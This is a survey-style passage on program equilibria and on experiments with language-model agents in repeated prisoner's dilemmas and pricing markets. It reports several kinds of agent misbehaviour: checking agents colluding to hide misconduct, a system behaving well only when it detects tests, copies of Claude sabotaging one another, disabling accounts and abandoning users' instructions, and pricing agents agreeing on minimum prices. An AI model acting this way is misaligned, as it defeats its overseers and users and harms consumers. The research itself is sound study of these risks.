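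Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show that intuition is a poor guide to what such programs do. Two copies of CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds friendlier than DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") because it cooperates by default. A proof that CupodBot defects against its copy would make it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. By the same argument, DupocBot cooperates with its copy, because it looks for a proof of cooperation instead.

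DupocBot also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, earning 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

The practical difficulty is having to prove things about the opponent. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) note that this may be impossible if the opponent is a large neural network.

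### Simulating the opponent

A program can instead run its opponent's code and copy the result. If both programs do only this, neither ever finishes. Reflective oracles avoid this regress in theory, but *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) offers a simpler solution, in which the program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. This resembles tit for tat, with a simulation in place of the previous round.

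When two copies meet, each may start a chain of simulations, which ends with probability p at each step. The last program in the chain cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that choice, so both players always cooperate and get a payoff of 3.

An unconditional defector gets 5 from such a program with probability p and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4p on average. This is at most 3 as long as p is at most 1/2. However, a program that defects only occasionally can do better than one that always defects. Suppose a rival cooperates with probability q each time it runs. It can't behave differently in the simulation, because it receives the same input there as in the real game. Its expected payoff is

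1 + 4p + (3 − 5p)q − (1 − p)q².

This equals 3 if the rival always cooperates. A rare defection gains the rival 2 if it happens in the real game and loses it 3 if it happens in the simulation, but the opponent simulates only with probability 1 − p. Occasional defection therefore benefits the rival if 2 is more than 3(1 − p), or p is above 1/3. Cooperation is fully stable only when p is at most 1/3.

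| Probability p of cooperating outright | Payoff of an unconditional defector | Best payoff of any rival | Average number of runs each copy needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.01** | 1.04 | 3 | 100 |
| **0.1** | 1.40 | 3 | 10 |
| **1/3** | 2.33 | 3 | 3 |
| **0.4** | 2.60 | 3.02 | 2.5 |
| **0.5** | 3.00 | 3.13 | 2 |

The limit on p depends on the payoffs. In the game used in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022), exploiting a cooperator earns 4 instead of 5, and p can be as high as 2/3.

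The last column shows how much computation stability requires. Each copy needs 1/p runs on average, counting its own, so a lower p deters defectors more strongly but takes longer. If every run reduces the player's payoff by 0.01, two copies with p = 0.01 each lose 1 to computing and keep 2. With p = 1/3, each loses only 0.03.

With any such penalty for computation, two copies of the simulating program are also no longer an exact equilibrium, as happened in rock-paper-scissors. A player facing the simulating program could submit one that always cooperates, still get 3 before the penalty, and be penalized for only one run. The opponent's best response would then be to defect. With p = 1/3, the player gains only 0.02 by switching, so the two copies are still very close to equilibrium. The exact-match program doesn't have this problem, because it defects against a program that always cooperates.

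Proof-based and simulation-based programs can also cooperate with each other. Oesterheld proves this for DupocBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program, provided PrudentBot tolerates the simulating program's occasional cooperation with defectors. The exact-match program cooperates with none of them. Oesterheld's result is encouraging for developers who never agreed on a method, although the proofs do not account for limits on how long a program can search.

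### Too many equilibria

Tennenholtz also proved a folk theorem, which describes every payoff that players can get in a program equilibrium. A set of payoffs qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- The players could get these payoffs in the original game by choosing their strategies independently, with or without randomising.
- Each player gets at least as much as it could still secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down.

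Players produce such payoffs by all submitting the same program, which assigns each player a strategy and punishes anyone whose code differs. A similar theorem holds for repeated games, but here the players need only one round.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the second condition requires only that each player gets at least 1. So in one equilibrium, the first player always cooperates and the second cooperates 60% of the time, which gives the first 1.8 and the second 3.8. The first player might find this unfair, but if it chose any other program, the second would defect and leave it with at most 1. The second player could cooperate as little as a third of the time, which would give it about 4.33 and the first player exactly 1. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because programs that always defect ignore the other's code.

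The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't determine whether players will cooperate or on what terms. Reading source code doesn't remove this problem of equilibrium selection. If one developer's program enforces equal cooperation and another's enforces the 60% arrangement, each treats the other as a deviator, and both defect.

The players still can't achieve some good outcomes because they choose independently. For example, programs with separate random numbers can't reproduce the shared coin toss in the meeting game.

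Simulation is harder with three or more players. If each of three programs simulates both of the others with probability 1 − p, every run starts 2(1 − p) new ones on average, and the number of runs can grow forever when p is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a random sequence that all the programs can read. The sequence determines how many layers of simulation to run, and each layer has fewer layers below it than the last. Simulating programs can then reach any payoffs that satisfy the folk theorem's conditions, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold it to. They can't reach all of these payoffs without shared randomness.

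### A machine-checked theory

Proofs about programs that reason about each other are easy to get wrong. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, therefore formalized the theory in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the approximately 159,000 lines. A reader has to trust only ten definitions and the underlying software.

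One of the proofs solves a problem that Critch and colleagues had left open, which is what happens when DupocBot meets CupodBot. Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever limit k they share on proof length. The argument uses the symmetry between the two programs:

1. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns DupocBot into CupodBot, and the reverse.
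2. The same swap turns any proof about the two programs into another valid proof of equal length. The two programs' searches therefore succeed or fail together.
3. The programs must then take opposite actions against each other.
4. DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

DupocBot gets 5 and CupodBot gets 0, so giving opponents the benefit of the doubt is costly here.

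The formal work also corrected a claim by Critch and colleagues about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". The program defects against every opponent once its limit on proof length is high enough, including the unconditional cooperator with which they had said it would cooperate. When the program defects, the quoted statement is automatically true, because the program doesn't cooperate. Proving the statement therefore makes it true, and Löb's theorem guarantees that a proof exists.

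Duclaux and colleagues determined the outcome for 69 of the 78 possible pairings of twelve programs. The other nine depend on an open question about how long a proof must be to show that a search for shorter proofs has failed. Most of the results about DupocBot hold only when k is above a value that nobody has calculated. The searches would take far too long to run, so the results are theorems about what the programs would do.

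### How much the programs need to know

Real AI agents rarely have access to each other's full code. They may be able to query another agent without seeing inside it, or know only which company built it. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over the programs it might face. A program cooperates if the probability is at least α that its opponent is one it would cooperate with if the opponent's identity were known. They call α the program's caution.

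Transparency ranges from 0, where each program receives no information about its opponent, to 1, where it receives the opponent's exact identity. At intermediate levels, the distribution favours programs similar to the true opponent, with similarity measured by either their actions or their code. The table shows the lowest transparency, tested in steps of 0.01, at which full cooperation was an equilibrium among eight programs.

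| Caution | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Similarity of actions** | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 1 |
| **Similarity of code** | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1 |

The change is abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and similarity of actions, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation is also an equilibrium.

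Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs become more common when they earn more than average. At or above the threshold, every population reached full cooperation. Below it, none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium above the threshold, but it can be unstable in a population. With full transparency, for example, a few copies of DupocBot earn as much as defectors do against defectors, and more against each other.

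These thresholds probably reflect the eight programs more than AI agents in general. At any transparency above 0, the true opponent always has the highest probability in the distribution, since no two of the eight programs have the same code or act alike against every opponent. A program that acted on the most likely candidate would therefore always identify its opponent. The programs in the study don't use this information, because they only add up probabilities and compare the total with α. The finding of a single threshold at each level of caution also depends on one answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, programs still cooperate at high transparency, but cooperation can also appear at low transparency and disappear before returning.

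A theorem in the same paper applies more widely. Suppose each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to the other player but takes a different action. If neither player randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game, so players in a prisoner's dilemma defect. Information about an opponent supports cooperation only if it reveals what the opponent will do in the game itself. Testing an AI system may not reveal this, because a system that can distinguish tests from real use could cooperate in every test and defect afterwards.

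### Cooperation and collusion

Whether people should welcome this kind of cooperation depends on whom the agents serve. When two firms' agents limit their requests to a shared server, both firms benefit. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, argue that training agents to be generous would be a poor substitute for this kind of cooperation. An agent with access to someone's bank account, for example, shouldn't give money away without permission. A program that cooperates only with cooperators can get the shared benefit without letting others exploit its owner.

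Suppose a developer uses two AI agents to check each other's work, and each can report the other's misconduct or stay silent. If both prefer mutual silence to mutual reporting, but each does better by reporting whether or not the other reports, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating means staying silent. The same programs make mutual silence an equilibrium. Unreported misconduct harms the developer, but the payoff table leaves out that harm because the developer is not a player. Duclaux and colleagues call this collusion, meaning that agents coordinate on an outcome that they prefer but that defeats the purpose of the arrangement.

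Designers may therefore want agents to be transparent to each other when they serve different people, but to know as little as possible about each other when they are meant to check each other. In the second case, designers can still show each agent's code to human auditors while hiding it from the other agents. But hiding code may not be enough if the agents are copies of one model, since each can learn a lot about the other from its own behaviour.

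In a zero-sum debate, no outcome is better for both debaters than another, so debaters who care only about winning have no reason to collude. They might have one if they also shared a hidden aim.

### Language models as programmers

Language models can already read and write programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed several models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84% when they replaced every name with a random string. These were 2025 models, and current ones are considerably more capable.

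In a second experiment, agents based on the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They played ten matches of ten rounds each. Between matches, the agents saw each other's programs and results and could rewrite their own programs. Some agents had instructions only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped.

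The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. The agents moved toward simple variants of tit for tat, which use only the history of play. This is weak evidence that language models can reach cooperative program equilibria, because players can reward and punish each other over ten rounds without reading any code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to simulate how populations of the three types would evolve. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the non-deceptive or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the plain payoff maximisers always took over. They describe these end points as approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three types of agent and didn't check whether another program would get a higher payoff.

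*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also has language models interpret one another's strategies as code and extends the approach to a foraging task. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma would test program equilibrium more directly, since players can't reward or punish each other in later rounds.

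## Experiments with language-model agents in repeated games and markets

Language models can also play games directly, choosing a move in each round instead of writing a program. When a game repeats without a known end, many outcomes can be equilibria, so researchers can infer little from a single cooperation rate or price about whether the agents are in equilibrium. Experiments are more informative when they vary the partner, the horizon or the wording and test whether play changes as the theory predicts.

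### Repeated prisoner's dilemmas

Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma normally depends on players meeting the same partner again, because they can then reward or punish that partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compares how often people and several open-weight models cooperate with a fixed partner and with shuffled partners.

| | Fixed partner | Shuffled partners |
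|---|---|---|
| **People** | 56.1% | 28.5% |
| **Qwen** | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemma** | 93% | 88% |
| **Phi** | 28.0% | 50.0% |

People cooperated about half as often with shuffled partners, a change in the direction theory predicts. Among the models, Gemma's cooperation fell the most, by 5 points, while Phi and Llama cooperated more when partners changed. Shuffled partners have little chance to punish a defection, so steady cooperation with them is hard to explain as equilibrium play.

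A general inability to respond to opponents probably doesn't explain the models' steady cooperation. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025), language models played in a tournament against 240 classical strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They did as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. When an opponent switched strategy partway through, the models adapted within a few rounds.

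How agents play also depends on details that don't change the payoffs. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), agents based on GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick played ten rounds in English, Vietnamese or Arabic. Exchanging messages made GPT-4o agents slightly less cooperative in all three languages, but made Llama agents more cooperative in Arabic. Pairs that included an agent with a selfish personality tended to cooperate less in English and Vietnamese, but personalities made little difference in Arabic.

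*Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) reports that agents based on Qwen3 and Phi-4 needed both repeated play and rivalry between groups to keep cooperating. A third model, Cogito, cooperated more overall, perhaps because it understood the game less well.

### Coordination between copies of one model

Kang cites tests from 2023 and 2024 in which language models often failed to reach an equilibrium in coordination games. Anthropic's more recent *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how copies of one model tend to make the same choice. This helps when players need to match, as in the meeting game, but hurts when they need to differ. In one test, 18 of 30 agents that started a software project at the same moment gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages, the agents settled on one strategy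 and all defected at the same time, which lowered their total payoff. Agents that shared a system for running jobs flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

The press paid more attention to two other results. In *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, an article for the Norwegian news site Digi.no, Knudsen (2026) reported that Anthropic's tests led to price coordination and sabotage. The price coordination and the sabotage occurred in separate experiments.

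In the sabotage experiment, three copies of a Claude model each had four hours to rewrite the same Python program in a different language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. All the models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts.

In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents agreed on a truce, though in some of these runs, one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

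Whether a truce is an equilibrium depends on what the agents want. An agent that cares only about its own language gains nothing by conceding, so endless conflict can be an equilibrium. If the agents also care about leaving a working program, the game is closer to the meeting game, because any agreement is better than none. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents chose a language by testing which version performed best, and the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions. The test worked like the mediator's coin toss in the meeting game, except that the agent assigned to Rust looked for performance measures that would favour Rust.

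### A duopoly worked through

Most market experiments use a pricing game in which sellers set prices at the same time and buyers respond. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, took theirs from earlier research on pricing algorithms. Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first firm sells

q₁ = 100·exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1),

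and the second firm's sales follow the same pattern. The final 1 represents customers who buy nothing.

Setting the derivative of profit to zero shows that a firm with a share s of all customers does best by charging 1 + 0.25/(1 − s). When both firms do this, each serves about 47% of customers and charges about 1.47. This price is the Nash equilibrium of a single round, also called the competitive price.

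A monopolist that owned both firms would gain nothing by moving customers from one to the other. Its best price is 1 + 0.25/u, where u is the share of customers who buy nothing. This gives a joint-monopoly price of about 1.92, at which 27% of customers buy nothing.

The table shows one firm's profit at these two prices.

| | Rival charges 1.47 | Rival charges 1.92 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 1.47** | 22 | 37 |
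| **Charge 1.92** | 12 | 34 |

With only these two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma in which charging 1.92 means cooperating. If a firm can choose any price, its best reply to a rival charging 1.92 is about 1.66, which earns 41.

If the game repeats indefinitely, the high price can also be an equilibrium. Suppose each firm charges 1.92 until someone undercuts, and 1.47 from then on. Undercutting gains about 7.4 once and loses about 11.5 in every later period. If a firm values each period's profit at δ times that of the period before, undercutting doesn't pay as long as

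7.4 ≤ 11.5·δ/(1 − δ),

which holds when δ is at least about 0.39. Charging 1.47 in every period is an equilibrium too, so this game also has an equilibrium selection problem.

### Sellers told to maximise long-run profit

Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment in late 2023 and early 2024 with GPT-4, now an old model. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw up to 100 past periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The researchers did not tell the agents the demand formula, that the rival was an AI agent, or when the market would close. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

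The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. Both made long-run profit the top priority. The first also told the agent not to undermine profitability. The second suggested trying risky or aggressive options and included a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales volume.

Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. The first led to higher prices than the second, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to the maximum. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for the second prompt and two later experiments.

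| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Competitive equilibrium** | 1.47 | 22.29 |
| **GPT-4, second prompt** | 1.689 | 28.62 |
| **GPT-4, second prompt with a preference for earlier profit** | 1.685 | 28.25 |
| **GPT-5.2, first prompt (February 2026)** | 1.79 | 27.19 |
| **Joint monopoly** | 1.92 | 33.75 |

The difference between the prompts probably did not come from new information about demand. When the researchers asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, all 20 answered yes under each prompt.

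The agents' written plans help explain the high prices. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, erased an agent's notes and inserted a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised prices by 0.039 on average, while inserting a sentence about undercutting lowered them by 0.038.

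Similar results appear in other markets. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that when model-run firms chose quantities instead of prices, they divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues found that in auctions where the winner pays its own bid, bidders earned an average of 11.5% of the item's value if the prompt stressed that lower bids bring higher profits, and 0.6% if it stressed that higher bids win more often.

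### How the information shown to agents affects prices

Competition is fiercer when two sellers offer identical goods, because buyers all choose the cheaper one. As in the traveller's dilemma, undercutting drives the price down, here close to cost. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) first tested standard learning algorithms in this market. Most pairs of algorithms ended with prices near cost, though some took millions of periods. One exception was UCB, which stayed near the price ceiling when it played a copy of itself.

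They then tested language models in two set-ups. In the first, the agent saw the full history, including its rival's prices, and set a price every period. Two such agents kept prices above cost. In the second, the agent saw only a summary of its own results, and every 25 periods it chose a probability for each possible price. Two of these agents soon ended up pricing close to cost.

To find out which difference mattered, the researchers separately changed parts of the first set-up in Fish and colleagues' market. Asking for probabilities instead of a single price left prices high. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history lowered prices most, although each version had only five runs and the results varied widely. The agents discussed their rival in 96% to 99% of their notes when they saw the full history and the rival's prices, and in 3% to 6% when they saw only a summary of their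 own results.

Sellers may have good reason to use such agents even when the agents don't keep prices high. Over 2,000 periods, agents with the summary took 71% to 72% of total profits against four standard algorithms, mostly by undercutting the algorithms before they had finished learning.

Some mixed pairs never settled on fixed prices. An agent with the full history would set a high price, and its rival would learn to undercut it. The first agent would then briefly cut its price to win customers back before raising it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost throughout this cycle.

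Anthropic placed three to eight agents with the same wholesale cost in a similar market, each aiming to maximise its own profit. When the agents could message each other privately, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which would be illegal for human sellers in many countries. Without direct messages, they still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone isn't evidence of coordination, because sellers with equal costs also charge equal prices in the competitive equilibrium. Judging whether these agents coordinated would require knowing how far their prices were above cost, which Anthropic does not report.

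### Equilibrium, imitation or obedience

Agents that keep prices high could be playing a repeated-game equilibrium, imitating what people have written about markets, or following their instructions. These explanations can overlap, but they lead to different predictions.

| Change to the experiment | Repeated-game equilibrium | Imitation of human text | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A new partner every round** | Cooperation mostly stops | Cooperation falls, as it does among people | Little change |
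| **A high chance that the market closes after each period** | The highest sustainable price falls | Depends on how familiar the situation is | Little change |
| **A rival designed to exploit the agent** | The rival gains nothing | The rival may gain | The rival may gain |
| **An unfamiliar story with the same payoffs and goal** | Possibly a different equilibrium | Behaviour changes | Little change |

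The results with shuffled partners are evidence against equilibrium play, at least for the models tested. Bichler and colleagues found further evidence when they matched the agent that sees the full history with a fast-learning algorithm. The algorithm stayed one or two price steps below the agent and took 71% of total profits over 300 periods. The agent took about 200 periods to give up its high price, which is far too slow to punish the algorithm effectively.

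Fish and colleagues find signs of reward and punishment. With the first prompt, when a seller changed its price by 0.10, its rival's price moved on average about 0.01 in the same direction in the next period, and the effect then faded gradually. But this response is too weak to support the monopoly price. If a seller permanently cut its price from 1.92 to 1.66, these estimates imply that its rival's price would eventually fall by only about 0.05, and the seller would earn about 39 per period instead of 34. The estimates describe average responses, so a large cut might still provoke a price war. The agents may also have feared a punishment that their rivals would not have carried out.

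The experiment in which the prompt gave agents a preference for earlier profit is less informative than it seems. Prices did not change, but theory predicts lower prices only if the agents become impatient enough, and the prompt gave no discount rate. Telling the agents that the market has a 70% chance of closing after each period would be a better test, because the threat of returning to 1.47 could then no longer support a price of 1.92.

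Hiding the rival's prices doesn't distinguish well between instruction-following and an equilibrium that relies on punishment either. Agents that follow instructions might set lower prices when they have less information, but agents in such an equilibrium would too, because they could no longer see exactly what to punish.

Most models cooperated much more than people did in the same prisoner's dilemma, which is some evidence against simple imitation. The models could still be reproducing written advice about cooperation or price wars, which may differ from how people play. Fish and colleagues note that nobody can yet reliably trace such a tendency to particular training documents. Researchers could test whether models reproduce this advice by training two otherwise identical models, one of them without texts on pricing strategy and competition law.

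Instructions clearly affect agents' behaviour, as the two pricing prompts and the auction prompts show, but they don't fully determine it. Neither pricing prompt asked for coordination, and the agents that conceded a programming contest gave up what their users had asked for. A prompt's wording probably also affects behaviour by making agents consider certain ideas. Agents told to prefer earlier profit were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars in their plans, perhaps because the instruction made them consider the future more.

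### Whether models have complete and stable preferences

To predict an equilibrium, an analyst has to know what the players want. An agent prompted to seek profit doesn't always want only profit, though the pricing experiments assume it does. When Fish and colleagues tested Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, as a monopolist's pricing agent, two of three runs stopped because the model refused the task. In one refusal, it explained that its advice might take advantage of consumers.

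The evidence on language models' preferences is mixed. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite five studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models behaved in ways consistent with maximising expected utility. They also cite 2025 work by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that challenges the idea that models have stable preferences that developers can steer. Hadfield and Koh consider the evidence insufficient even for the models of that time.

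Two 2026 studies cited by Kang also find inconsistencies. Yamin and colleagues found that models' stated probabilities systematically failed to match their decisions. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik found that choices between risky options departed substantially from expected utility and depended heavily on the prompt and the model. They describe the choices as closer to noisy sampling.

The consistency of an agent's choices doesn't settle whether its preferences are complete. An agent with incomplete preferences may choose consistently by acting on one completion of them, and noise may make an agent with complete preferences choose inconsistently. The small-improvement test could help separate these cases if researchers repeat each question many times.

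Suppose a model chooses A and B equally often when offered both, and prefers a slightly improved A to the original 90% of the time. If it has a single utility function and its choices are equally noisy in every comparison, as in quantal response, it should also prefer the improved A to B 90% of the time. A rate of 55% would suggest that A and B are incomparable under the model's preferences. It could also mean that choices are noisier when the options are very different, so researchers should let the model answer that it cannot rank the options, and check whether it still gives that answer when the question is reworded.

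If a model's preferences are incomplete, the analyst has to consider the larger set of equilibria that vector payoffs allow. If they are complete but change with the prompt, each prompt creates a different game, so an equilibrium calculated for one version of a pricing agent may not apply after its owner edits a sentence in the prompt.
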